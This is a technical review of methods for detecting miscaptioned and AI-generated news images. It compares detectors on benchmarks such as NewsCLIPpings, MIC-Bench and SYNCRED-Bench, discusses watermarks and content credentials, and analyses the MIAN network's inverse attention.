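| Network of Abdelnabi and colleagues (2021) | Yes | 84.7% |
| SNIFFER (2024) | Yes | 88.4% |
| MUSE, six cosines (2024) | Yes | 90.0% |
| AITR, a larger network that includes the six cosines (2024) | Yes | 93.3% |

MUSE, using six numbers, did better than a language model that writes explanations. One version performed well after training on only 710 examples, so the pattern it relies on must be simple. The genuine pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from four major news sites, and a search engine can often find the original article or a very similar one. The median similarity between the post's image and the best retrieved image was 0.91 for genuine pairs and 0.69 for mismatched ones. A classifier can therefore do well by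 treating a post as genuine whenever the web contains something nearly identical.

That shortcut fails on recaptioned photographs. In VERITE, AITR separated genuine pairs from those whose caption belonged to another image with 81.0% accuracy. Its accuracy in separating genuine pairs from miscaptioned ones was only 51.8%, close to guessing, and it caught just 13.0% of the miscaptioned pairs. The similarity between the post's caption and the retrieved text was higher for miscaptioned pairs (median 0.46) than for genuine ones (0.32), when it should have been lower.

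Abdelnabi and colleagues had already worried about this. They removed retrieved items that exactly matched a genuine post and came from the same website, and the accuracy of one version of their network fell from 84.2% to 80.3%. They took the small drop as a sign that the network does more than find exact matches. They may be right, but their filter left in copies from other websites and near-copies from the same one, and MUSE can exploit both.

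A buyer can therefore learn little from a score above 90% on NewsCLIPpings about how well a detector handles photographs with a false date or place. Researchers have continued to use the data set, for example in *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025). More recent work tests detectors on posts that people actually shared. For *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues collected 5,704 posts from X that users had reviewed through Community Notes, about half of them misleading. They left out manipulated and AI-generated images, arguing that these often need a separate forensic analysis.

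Social-media posts make poor search queries because they are full of jokes, hashtags and allusions, so the researchers' system first has a vision-language model turn the post into a self-contained claim and write queries from it. The system then searches by text and by image, and another model extracts the relevant passages from the articles found. Text searches produced 79.4% of these passages and image searches 20.6%, so a system that used only reverse image search would miss most of the evidence.

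Their detector, TRENT, compares the text with the evidence, the image with the evidence, and the text with the image. For each comparison between two vectors a and b, it passes on both vectors, the absolute differences between their corresponding entries, and the products of those entries, rather than reducing the comparison to a cosine. For example, if a is (0.8, 0.2) and b is (0.8, −0.2), their cosine is 0.88, which suggests a close match, but the differences are 0 and 0.4, which show that the second entries disagree. TRENT outperformed earlier specialised detectors and commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

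### Recovering the date, place and source

A fact-checker who finds an earlier copy of a photograph usually wants to know who is in it, what is happening, where and when it was taken, and who published it first. Answering these questions separately makes it harder to miss one false detail among several true ones, as the Thunberg post shows, than only checking whether the old and new captions are similar.

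| Question | According to the post | According to the earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Greta Thunberg | Greta Thunberg |
| What? | Police arrest her | Police arrest her |
| Where? | Rome | Malmö |
| When? | October 2026 | July 2023 |

The two matching rows would raise an overall similarity score, but a row-by-row comparison finds two contradictions, either of which is enough to refute the caption.

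Researchers have also begun to automate this step. COVE, a 2025 system by Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych that Zeng and colleagues cite, predicts both the context of an out-of-context image and whether its caption is true. The 2026 system for posts on X extracts the who, what, where, when and why of each post before it searches. This can expose a false claim about a person even when nobody recognises the face. One post in that collection claimed that a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman at an Al Qaeda training camp. According to the retrieved evidence, the photograph dated from 1978, and the congresswoman was not born until 1982.

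Searching for earlier copies of a photograph can disprove its claimed date more easily than confirm it. If the festival photograph was online in 2015, it can't have been taken in 2022, regardless of who posted the copy or what the caption said. But if the oldest copy found is from June 2022, an older one may exist that the search engine hasn't indexed. The source is also hard to confirm, because the account that posted the oldest copy found may have copied the picture from someone else.

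Sometimes the picture itself narrows down where it was taken. The word "polis" on the officer's uniform rules out Rome even without the Guardian article. A program can use such clues only if it can read or recognise them and has the background information to interpret them.

### Details that don't belong

A generated picture can contain details that clash with its caption, such as the traffic on the wrong side of the road in the Abuja picture, even though it has no original scene to recover. MIC, the detector that Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, checks for such details.

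They trained and tested it on MIC-Bench, a data set built from 4,406 captions of New York Times photographs. Each caption appears once with its authentic photograph and once with an AI-edited copy in which one detail is wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote the editing instructions, and GPT-Image-1.5 carried them out. In one edited picture, Nigeria's president Muhammadu Buhari votes in his hometown wearing Ghanaian ceremonial dress. In another, a protester in New Delhi holds up a sign in German. Two people checked every picture in the test set and removed those with an unrealistic image, a botched edit or a wrong explanation.

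MIC is a small vision-language model that was further trained in two stages. In the first stage, it learned to imitate model answers, each containing a verdict, the type of detail, a description of that detail and an explanation. In the second, it generated eight answers to each example, and the training reinforced those that earned a higher reward than the average of the eight. A correct verdict counted most towards the reward, followed by the correct type of detail.

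Zeng and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for consistent pairs and the F1 for inconsistent ones.

| Test | MIC | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs, with wrong details that also occur in the training data | 94.9 | 64.0 |
| Wrong details that the training data lack, such as an unfamiliar flag | 90.3 | 63.1 |
| Flags and signs, after training without any examples of either | 83.9 | 63.4 |
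| Generated images on both sides | 84.9 | 63.4 |

The other models scored between 39.9 and 64.0 on the first test. SNIFFER scored only 46.7, which is unsurprising because Qi and colleagues designed it for authentic photographs with captions from other events. The comparison doesn't include the strongest general models, and the only commercial model was GPT-5.4-mini.

The main tests have a design flaw. Every inconsistent image is generated and every consistent one is authentic, so a program could get a perfect score by ignoring the caption and flagging whatever looks generated. The results for the other models in the comparison don't rule this out. The closest to a forensic detector is MiRAGe, which is designed to tell generated news from real news. It scored 53.1, but Zeng and colleagues tested the released version without training it on MIC-Bench, and it flagged too many authentic photographs.

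The researchers did run a control, shown in the last row of the table. For each of 200 captions, another image generator, FLUX.2, made one picture with a harmless addition, such as a pickup truck in Texas or a yellow taxi in New York, and one with a wrong detail. A program that flagged every generated image would have an F1 of 66.7 on the inconsistent pairs and 0 on the consistent ones, for a macro-F1 of 33.3. CLIP did little better, at 34.5, while MIC reached 84.9. MIC also did worse when the researchers withheld the caption, as one would expect if it compares the caption with the image.

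So MIC does more than detect generated images, but the control doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes to the 94.9 score. Some of the ten-point drop may be due to the change of generator, since MIC also did worse on FLUX.2 images in a separate test. MIC could also be using the type of edit as a cue, since the harmless edits add an ordinary object while the misleading ones typically replace something.

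None of the tests pairs an authentic photograph with a contradictory caption, so a buyer can't tell from the results whether MIC would detect the Swedish uniform in the Thunberg photograph. A fairer data set would include all four combinations of authentic or generated images with fitting or contradictory captions.

MIC's mistakes also show how much this test depends on background knowledge. In 11 of 30 errors that Zeng and colleagues examined, it overlooked a cultural detail, such as a Filipino formal shirt on an American politician at a campaign rally. In nine others, it assigned a detail to the wrong country or brand. For example, it correctly flagged the rifles in a picture from Burkina Faso but identified them as Russian when they were Italian.

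### When the search goes wrong

Tests that rely on a search fail when the search finds nothing relevant. This happened for 919 of the 5,704 posts from X, or about one in six. Community Notes contributors had already reviewed these posts using sources they considered trustworthy, so evidence probably existed for many of them. The automated search excluded the main social-media sites, partly to avoid finding the notes themselves.

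A detector has even less evidence to use while a story is breaking. Almost half of the articles that the researchers collected (49.9%) appeared after the post they were meant to help check. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also tested their detector using only articles older than the post, which is the fairer test for a program that must judge a post on the day it appears.

Reverse image search is little help in checking first-hand photographs. When a witness posts a picture of a flood taken an hour ago, the search should find no earlier copy. It will also find none if somebody photographs a flooded street and gives the wrong town. A program that has learned from NewsCLIPpings that genuine pictures have near-copies online may flag both posts, while one that treats an empty result as a pass will let both through. Without other evidence, such as the original file or a second witness, the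 photograph's origin remains unknown.

The search can fail even when a picture has been online for years. Abdelnabi and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs along with evidence, and for about 12% of the pairs the workers found nothing that helped them decide. Some of these pictures showed generic scenes, or the same person in a similar setting. For others, the reverse search had missed the image, and the pictures found by searching for the caption were unrelated or inconclusive.

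Wrong results are more dangerous than missing ones because they can look like confirmation. Abdelnabi and colleagues saw no contradictory evidence in their experiments, but their photographs came from four established news organisations. A viral photograph may appear on many pages that repeat the same false caption. Filtering by website reputation helps only partly. In the study of posts on X, the researchers could remove 1,404 articles from sources rated low in credibility, but another 18,536 of the 44,559 pages they retrieved came from sites with no rating. A program that counts how many pages agree with a caption may count copies as independent confirmation, so it should also check which page came first and whether the others depend on it.

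## Testing whether the image or text was made up

Comparing a text with an image measures how well they agree, and in a fabricated post they agree because someone made one to fit the other. A forger can write a caption and use it as the prompt for an image generator. The resulting picture may well score higher on embedding similarity than an honest news photograph, whose caption often mentions people and events outside the frame. A careless forger may leave in a detail that clashes with the caption, which MIC is designed to detect, but a good forgery has no such clash, so comparing the text and image won't expose it.

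When a forged notice or screenshot contains the whole false claim, the caption may only repeat it, leaving nothing independent to compare with the image. The evidence must then come from traces in the image file, records of the file's origin, or outside sources that show whether the claim is true.

### Finding a local edit

Older forensic detectors look for changes to part of a real photograph. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) describes the common changes. Splicing pastes in a piece of another image, copy-move duplicates a piece of the same image, and inpainting deletes a piece and fills the gap with synthetic pixels. The altered region may have a different history from the rest of the picture, and most tests look for signs of that.

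A camera's sensor and internal processing leave a faint pattern of noise across the whole photograph, and a region pasted from another camera will interrupt it. The program Noiseprint, for example, is trained to extract such patterns and draws a heatmap in which bright areas suggest an edit.

JPEG compression can also leave signs of a splice. It divides an image into small blocks and rounds the numbers that describe each block to multiples of a fixed step. Suppose a camera saves a photograph with a step of 5, and a forger pastes something into it and saves it again with a step of 3. In the untouched parts, a value of 5 becomes 6, 10 becomes 9, 15 stays at 15 and 20 becomes 21. The values 3, 12 and 18 never occur there, but they do occur in a pasted region that never went through the first save. Finding them in only one part of the picture is therefore a reason to suspect a splice.

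Some programs check shadows and lighting, though a forger can make a false shadow look natural, as in the altered photograph of Alice Weidel.

Each test suits some edits better than others, so researchers have combined them. Bhagtani and colleagues describe a system that merges the results of four compression tests and a noise test. But a forger who knows the tests can evade them. For example, researchers have fooled detectors by adding a real camera's noise to a synthetic image.

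AI editing tools may generate only the selected region of a photograph and splice it into the original, or they may regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) found in *TGIF* that traditional programs for locating edits could detect the spliced kind but failed on regenerated pictures. Once every pixel has passed through the same generator, no boundary remains between old and new. A detector of generated images may flag such a picture, but it can't show which part changed. In the *TGIF2* tests (2026), some recent programs located spliced edits reliably but still struggled with regenerated pictures.

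A flag on a regenerated picture is therefore hard to interpret, because the detector gives the same result whether someone used AI to remove a speck of dust or a person. Only the original photograph, or a trustworthy record of the edits, shows what was removed.

Detectors can also miss local edits. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The researchers also found the originals of 20 edited images and tested both versions on 24 detectors. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the detectors accepted both versions as real. In one pair that none of the detectors told apart, someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

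A detector's training also limits which edits it can find. In *Venus-DeFakerOne* (GuangJian Team, 2026), researchers at Ant Group trained versions of one detector on different types of forgery and tested each version on every type. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | Forged documents | Edited photographs | Manipulated faces | Wholly generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 89.5 | 55.5 | 29.2 | 44.3 |
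| Edited photographs only | 66.6 | 74.6 | 64.3 | 74.5 |
| Faces only | 13.8 | 47.6 | 88.7 | 45.8 |
| Generated images only | 13.9 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 92.9 |
| All four | 92.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 96.8 |

The version trained only on generated images scored 13.9% on documents, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because most of the test documents were forgeries and it labeled nearly all of them as genuine. The single broad detector in the last row achieved its strong results after training on 12.5 million images. An earlier version, trained on 2 million images of all four types, did worse than the specialist detectors on everything except documents.

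Shrinking an image before testing it can also destroy the evidence. When the GuangJian Team replaced the vision-language model in their detector with either of two newer ones, results on documents fell by more than 10%. They think this happened because the newer models compress the visual input more heavily, which may be efficient for describing a picture but loses small irregularities at the edges of letters. Yu and colleagues trained the same detector at two input sizes, 336 and 518 pixels a side. The larger size reduced false positives from 8.6% to 1.7% and caught slightly more fakes.

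### Detecting wholly generated images

A detector has to judge a wholly generated image as a whole, because there is no original to recover and no edited region to locate. Most detectors learn to do this from large numbers of real and generated examples. Some look for the regular patterns that many generators leave in the fine detail when they enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture. Others convert the image to a vector with a large pretrained model such as CLIP and classify the vector. A third kind passes the image through part of a generator and measures how much the image changes, because generated images tend to change less than photographs.

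All of these methods have trouble with unfamiliar generators, which may leave different traces. *Fleet* (2026) reports how existing detectors performed on ProGAN, a generator from 2017, and on Google's recent Nano Banana Pro.

| Detector | ProGAN images caught | Nano Banana Pro images caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 100.0% | 57.6% | 25.0% |
| CLIPDetection | 98.8% | 56.6% | 24.2% |
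| AIDE | 99.5% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| SAFE | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

SAFE is nearly perfect on images from the old generator and useless on those from the new one, Nano Banana Pro. FreqNet and CLIPDetection seem to do better on Nano Banana Pro, but they also flag about a quarter of genuine images as fake, so much of their apparent success comes from flagging many images, whether real or fake.

Images from newer generators aren't always harder to detect, so a generator's release date doesn't predict which detectors will fail on it. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on 33 generators. The accuracy of one detector, B-Free, dropped from 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 77.0% on Midjourney v7. Another, PatchCraft, scored about 85% on both but only 38.5% on Stable Diffusion 3, which was released between them.

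Detectors did even worse on the images that Yu and colleagues collected. The ten purely visual detectors they tested caught an average of 27.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the genuine photographs. One of them scored 60.6% in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fakes and on genuine images), compared with an average of 95.0% on eight earlier test sets. Part of the reason may be that many earlier collections came from artists and accounts that openly post AI images, whereas a fake made to pass as news is likely to look more like a photograph.

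General-purpose vision-language models did better, even without training specific to this task. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60.0% of the fakes with 1.6% false positives. But these models rely partly on evidence outside the depicted scene. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the surrounding post from 126 images, the share that GPT-5.6 caught fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. In one case, it rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. The models also use background information about events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

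It is sensible for a model to use such clues, as a fact-checker would, but its score then doesn't reliably predict how it will judge an unmarked picture of an unfamiliar event. Some of the pictures may also have been in the models' training data, along with articles exposing them. Unlike the vision-language models, the visual detectors did better with cropped pictures, catching on average 5 percentage points more of the fakes without the surrounding text and buttons. A system that uses both should therefore give the cropped picture to the visual detector and the whole post to the vision-language model.

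Commercial services vary just as much. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 79 fake and 21 real images, chosen to be difficult. Neural Defend caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged three real images. Hive AI caught only 30.4% and flagged no real ones. Twenty-one real images are too few to estimate reliably how often either service would raise false alarms in everyday use. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since calling every image fake would score 79%, well above Hive's 45%.

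### Compressed and reposted images

Most images in circulation have been resized, compressed or screenshotted several times, and each step can erase a generator's traces or add new ones. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on detection using images from 42 generators and 35 kinds of processing, applied in chains of up to five steps. They made the generated images from descriptions of real ones so that a detector couldn't tell the two groups apart by their subjects.

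Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 50%. RINE had scored 97.3% on GenImage, an older data set, but scored 44.3% on the hardest set of processed images. The best conventional detector tested without further training scored 55.0%, and the best one trained on the researchers' data scored 75.2%.

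A detector can have a good ROC-AUC and still use a badly placed threshold. On unprocessed images from one generator, a detector called DMID had a ROC-AUC of about 92% but caught only 35% of the fakes at its default threshold. It ranked the images well, but most of the generated ones scored just below the threshold. A buyer can correct this by using suitable examples to choose a new threshold, but that wouldn't help a detector that ranks images no better than chance.

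Repeated JPEG compression mainly makes conventional detectors miss fakes, while neural compression, in which an AI model shrinks and rebuilds the file, mainly makes them flag genuine photographs. Vision-language models flagged more of both the fake and the genuine images after every type of processing, so their true positive rate rose even though they got worse at telling the two apart.

The best remedy may be to find a better copy of the image. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier evidence that detectors are more reliable on the first copy of an image to appear online. Upload dates can be wrong, but image quality also helps show which copy has been processed least. A reverse image search is worth running even for a suspected AI image, because it may turn up a cleaner file to test.

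### Notices, screenshots and documents

Image generators used to garble lettering, which made forged documents easy to spot. Recent ones can produce a convincing exam notice, bank receipt or news page. *SYNCRED-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can detect such forgeries. It contains 600 images made with GPT Image 2, in Chinese and English, divided equally among six types: news layouts, official notices, app and web pages, certificates and receipts, charts, and exam or admission papers. Some of the fakes look like clean screenshots, and others like scans, faxes, photographs of a screen or compressed reposts. The benchmark also includes 450 real images of the same types for comparison.

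With false positives capped at 5%, fifteen vision-language models caught an average of 10.5% of the generated images. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 55.3%, while the other thirteen averaged about 2.5%. The table gives results for some of the detectors at their normal settings and for 20 university students who judged a sample of 100 generated and 100 real images.

| Judge | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
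|---|---|---|
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| AI-vs-Real (open-source detector) | 78.7% | 69.1% |
| Individual people | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Majority vote of five people | 63.0% | 27.0% |

Llama and AI-vs-Real caught the most fakes, but only by flagging most of the real images as well. Under the 5% cap, Llama caught none and AI-vs-Real caught 2.5%.

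The 5% cap on false positives slightly disadvantages cautious models, because Yang and colleagues adjusted the threshold only for models that exceeded the cap. GPT-5.4, with a false positive rate of 2.4%, might have caught more fakes with a looser threshold and still met the limit. The 10.5% average is therefore probably somewhat lower than these models could achieve with tuning.

To find out why the models failed, the researchers read the explanations that came with the wrong verdicts. Of these, 66.1% mentioned the structured layout as a reason to believe the image, 61.1% mentioned the conventions of screenshots or user interfaces, 46.9% mentioned typography, and 46.0% mentioned lighting or camera angle. The models treated a correct format as evidence of a real source. But a correctly placed seal doesn't show that a notice is real, because anyone who knows the format can copy it, and so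 can a generator that has learned from many official notices.

Yang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not reflect what led to its verdict, but the detection rates for different styles of image support their reading. Compared with clean digital versions, the commercial vision-language models' detection rate was 11.1 percentage points lower for fakes that looked like photographs of a screen and 10.3 points lower for those that looked like cropped reposts. Ordinary compression had almost no effect. Blurred letters or a crooked edge seem natural in a photograph of a screen, even when they might otherwise have exposed the forgery. The effect doesn't extend to every worn-looking document, since the models caught more fakes in the style of scans and faxes.

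All 600 generated images came from one generator, so a detector's results could depend on that generator's particular traces. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used four recent generators and compared 10,000 real with 10,000 generated screenshots and documents in 28 languages. They gave all the files the same format and matched the two groups by topic and type. None of the 14 specialised detectors and three vision-language models they tested exceeded 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best, GAPL, caught 76.2% of the fakes but also flagged 17.5% of the real images as fake. GPT-5.4 flagged only 2.6% of the real images but caught just 37.8% of the fakes.

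Text in an image seems to interfere with many detectors. These programs look for traces of a generator in an image's fine detail, and the sharp edges of letters add more detail of the same kind. Gram-Net's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.6% on the images with the least text to 45.6% on those with the most. These figures combine real and generated images, so part of the fall could come from a different mix of the two at each level of text.

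Better lettering also appears to make fakes harder to detect. Text-recognition software could read 70.0% of the names and figures that GPT Image 2 had been told to include, but only 41.8% of those in images from Qwen-Image-2. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 74.3% for GPT Image 2 and 95.2% for Qwen-Image-2. However, the accuracies listed for GPT Image 2 are identical to those for the whole benchmark, so it isn't clear how well the comparison separates the generators.

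Ordinary handling of the files reduced the detectors' accuracy the most. After JPEG compression, a detector called DFFreq classified every image as real. With random noise added, it flagged 99.6% of the fakes but also 98.8% of the real images. GAPL's accuracy dropped to 49.9% on images with the wavy interference pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen.

The GuangJian Team report a much better result for their own detector, which correctly identified 68 of 71 GPT Image 2 pictures (95.8%). The set contained only generated images, so the result doesn't show how many real documents the detector would flag.

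### What a flag is worth

Hive AI has the best result on documents in the table above, catching 75.2% of fakes with 0.9% false positives. Suppose a platform uses it to check 10,000 notices, screenshots and documents, of which 200 are generated.

- Fakes caught: 200 × 0.752 ≈ 150
- False alarms: 9,800 × 0.009 ≈ 88
- Share of flags that are right: 150 / (150 + 88) ≈ 63%

More than a third of the flagged images would be real, and 50 fakes would go undetected. The flags are still useful for choosing which 238 images a person should look at first. They aren't accurate enough for labeling posts as fake automatically, since 88 people would see a genuine document marked as a forgery.

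Even the 63% is uncertain, partly because the 0.9% false positive rate is based on only four errors in 450 real images. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.3%. At 2.3%, there would be 225 false alarms, and only 40% of the flags would be right. The share of fakes caught may also be different on other material. If Hive caught only 30.4% of them, as in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, there would be 61 hits and the original 88 false alarms, so 41% of the flags would be right.

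### Watermarks and content credentials

Provenance data can avoid much of this guesswork because it records a file's origin. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the two main kinds, watermarks and content credentials. A generator puts a watermark, such as SynthID, into the pixels. Content credentials are a cryptographically signed record attached to the file, following a standard called C2PA. Generators, cameras and editing programs can all add them.

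| Result of the check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI watermark found | A generator that uses the watermark produced or edited the image | How much the generator changed, and whether the claim is true |
| No watermark found | Very little | Whether another generator made the image, or processing damaged the mark |
| Valid content credentials | The signer vouched for this record of the file's origin | Whether the signer is trustworthy, and whether the caption is true |
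| No content credentials | Very little | Almost everything, since many genuine files have none |

The watermark in the picture of the elderly couple in Paris was strong evidence that AI had produced it, but a watermark doesn't show whether AI invented a scene or sharpened a real photo. One post that Yu and colleagues collected, about someone arriving at a hospital, described its picture as AI-enhanced, and fact-checkers had also found a watermark in it. A checker would still need the original picture to learn what the enhancement changed.

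The absence of a mark proves little because the schemes are voluntary. Some generators add no mark, and much older material has none. Suppose an image is as likely as not to be generated, and half of all generated images carry a watermark that the checker can read. If the checker finds none, the probability that the image is generated falls from one half to one third, which is still too high to rule out that it was generated.

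Visible marks are weaker evidence, whether present or missing. Cropping removes the Sora logo, as it did in the picture of the train, and anyone could paste the logo onto genuine footage to discredit it. Yang and colleagues recommend stronger use of hidden watermarks, which they say are increasingly able to survive cropping, compression and resizing. A signed record attached to the original file won't automatically carry over to a screenshot, because a screenshot is a new file.

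### Checking invented text

Watermarks and forensic detectors deal with how someone made a picture. A similar test for text, which checks whether AI wrote it, does little to show whether a post is fake. It would flag an accurate story that a reporter used AI to translate or shorten, and it would pass a false story written by a person. Knowing whether AI wrote the text can help someone trace a network of automated accounts, but judging the post itself requires checking whether its claims are true.

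The check therefore starts with the claims. The Thunberg post alleged an arrest in Rome and quoted an Interpol director. A fact-checker can test either claim without the photograph, by looking for a report of the arrest or for any sign that the director exists. Names, quotations, dates and figures are good places to start because they can be checked against independent records. The evidence retrieval that helps with mismatched posts can also find these records, but here the program compares them only with the text.

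Checking a forged notice with its supposed issuer is often easier than analysing the image. One of the images that Yang and colleagues made is a notice that an exam has been postponed. A forensic detector has to determine whether the paper texture and typography came from a generator, and may get it wrong, but a student can look at the exam board's website. That check works equally well whether the forger used GPT Image 2, a photo editor or a printer, and no new generator will make it obsolete. A program can do the same check if it first reads the text in the image and identifies the supposed issuer.

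Outside evidence is not always available. Private receipts, medical reports and chat messages have no public record to compare them with, and a search about a breaking event may find nothing yet. In those cases, as with the alleged attack on the couple in Paris, "unsupported" is a more accurate verdict than "false".

### Generated isn't false, and unaltered isn't true

*SYNCRED-Bench* counts every generated image as untrustworthy and every real one as acceptable. Yang and colleagues adopted this rule to keep the test simple, and they warn that it doesn't measure truth. If a shop used AI to design a notice with its correct opening hours, a detector that flagged the notice would correctly identify the image as generated but wrongly treat its message as untrustworthy. A detector could just as easily accept a false message because the image is real. A genuine photograph of a letter isn't evidence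 that the letter's contents are true, and recaptioned photographs, such as the one of the Lahore fire, are also unaltered.

A fact-checking system should therefore treat a detector's flag as evidence about the image and examine the post's claims separately.

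## Training one network to find both kinds

A network can also learn from whole posts, each with a text, an image and a label that marks it true or fake. Most such networks are fusion networks, which turn the text and the image into vectors, combine the vectors and pass the result to a classifier. The two kinds of fake give the network conflicting evidence about what agreement between text and image means. When a mismatch is visible, the text and image agree less than they do in most genuine news, so the network learns to treat agreement as a sign of truth. In a fabricated post they agree well, so the post looks genuine to the network.

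Early networks joined the text and image vectors end to end, according to *Multimodal Matching-aware Co-attention Networks with Mutual Knowledge Distillation for Fake News Detection* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Later ones, such as SAFE, added a measure of how similar the text and image are. Others, such as HMCAN, used co-attention, which matches each word with the most relevant parts of the image, and each part of the image with the most relevant words. Co-attention combines the text and image even when they don't belong together, so Hu and colleagues first used a pretrained model to assess how well they match, then used its output to scale the combined vector. Their network reached an accuracy of 0.911 on Weibo17, compared with 0.885 for HMCAN and 0.763 for SAFE.

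*Cross-modal Consistency Learning with Fine-grained Fusion Network for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes another weakness of attention. People who make fake news try to keep the text and image relevant to each other, so the parts that match reveal little. If a picture shows a fish with a pig's head, the word "fish" draws attention to the body, while the head, which reveals the fake, gets a low weight. The paper's network therefore separates the word-region pairs with low similarity from the rest and searches them for contradictions.

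### The steps of MIAN

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed dividing fake news posts into fabricated and mismatched ones, built the Multimodal Inverse Attention Network (MIAN) to detect both kinds without outside evidence. It processes a post in five steps.

1. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns the text into 196 token vectors. ViT, a pretrained image model, takes a copy of the image resized to 224 by 224 pixels and produces a vector for each of its 196 patches.
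2. Two blocks look for oddities within each modality. The "local-to-local" block compares tokens with other tokens and patches with other patches. The "local-to-global" block compares each token or patch with a summary of the whole text or image.
3. Cross-attention compares the text with the image in both directions.
4. In each of these comparisons, inverse attention produces a second set of weights that favours whatever matches least, and a gate mixes the two results.
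5. The network joins all the resulting vectors, and a classifier decides whether the post is real or fake.

The third step is meant for mismatched posts, and the second for fabricated ones, since a pig's snout fits badly with the fish's body beside it. The printed equations for cross-attention take the queries, keys and values all from the text. This is probably a mistake, because the image would then play no part in the comparison.

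The blocks for fabricated posts check for content that doesn't belong together. They receive no separate measurements of noise or compression, and resizing the image may remove much of the fine detail that forensic detectors use. MIAN might detect the merged heads in the picture of the elderly Parisian couple, but these blocks would have much less to detect in a generated picture without such faults.

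### What inverse attention does

The inverse weights come from a short formula:

inverse weights = softmax(A − attention)

Zhang and colleagues call A a "scalar matrix" but don't give its values. The simplest reading is that every entry is the same number, say 1. Suppose a token's attention weights for three patches are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Softmax turns those into weights of about 0.22, 0.37 and 0.41, so the patch that best matched the token now has the smallest weight.

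If the patches have the values 10, 20 and 30, ordinary attention passes on 14 and inverse attention about 21.8. The gate then computes a number g between 0 and 1 from both results and mixes them:

output = g × ordinary result + (1 − g) × inverse result

With g at 0.6, the output is about 17.1.

On this reading, A has no effect. Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing:

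e^(A − aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(A − aⱼ) = e^(−aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−aⱼ)

The weights in the example are 0.22, 0.37 and 0.41 whether A is 1 or 100. In mathematics, "scalar matrix" usually means a matrix with one number repeated along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That kind of matrix wouldn't cancel, but it would favour pairing each token with the patch in the same position, which makes no sense for a text and an image.

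The formula also produces much weaker contrasts on a full image than on three patches. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so the largest inverse weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest. Suppose one of 196 patches has an attention weight of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1 equally. That patch then has an inverse weight of about 0.0021, and each of the others has 0.0051, which is almost exactly 1/196. The result is close to a plain average of the whole image, with one patch given less weight.

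This kind of average can't single out a contradiction. The attention from the word "fish" to the pig's snout may be almost zero, but so is its attention to a patch of empty background, so both get the same inverse weight. The same is true of the blank tokens that pad short texts to 196 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues add a mask to reduce the influence of missing information.

Inverse attention may still help, because the classifier can use an average of the image alongside the parts that match the text, but that is not the reason its name suggests. A simple control would be to replace every inverse weight with 1/196 and retrain the network, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

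### MIAN's accuracy, whole and with parts removed

On Weibo17, MIAN reached an accuracy of 0.936, while the best of the six methods it was compared with reached 0.918. MIAN also came first on Weibo21 and on two collections from American fact-checking sites, GossipCop and PolitiFact. The PolitiFact test set has only 89 posts, so MIAN's lead of 0.031 there amounts to about three posts.

The scores listed for MIAN's rivals are an unreliable basis for comparison. One network, CMC, has the same seven figures on GossipCop as on PolitiFact, which is almost certainly a copying error. Another, MSACA, has an accuracy of 0.903 on Weibo17 in this comparison, but it averaged 0.941 over five runs when Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained it themselves for *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*. That is slightly above MIAN's score. They may have cleaned or divided the data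 differently, but a lead of one or two points between papers is clearly weak evidence that one design is better.

To find out what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of MIAN and measured its accuracy again.

| Version of MIAN | Weibo17 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.936 | 0.901 |
| Without the local-to-global block | 0.906 | 0.895 |
| Without inverse attention in that block | 0.910 | 0.901 |
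| Without inverse attention in the local-to-local block | 0.913 | 0.893 |
| Without inverse attention between text and image | 0.908 | 0.898 |

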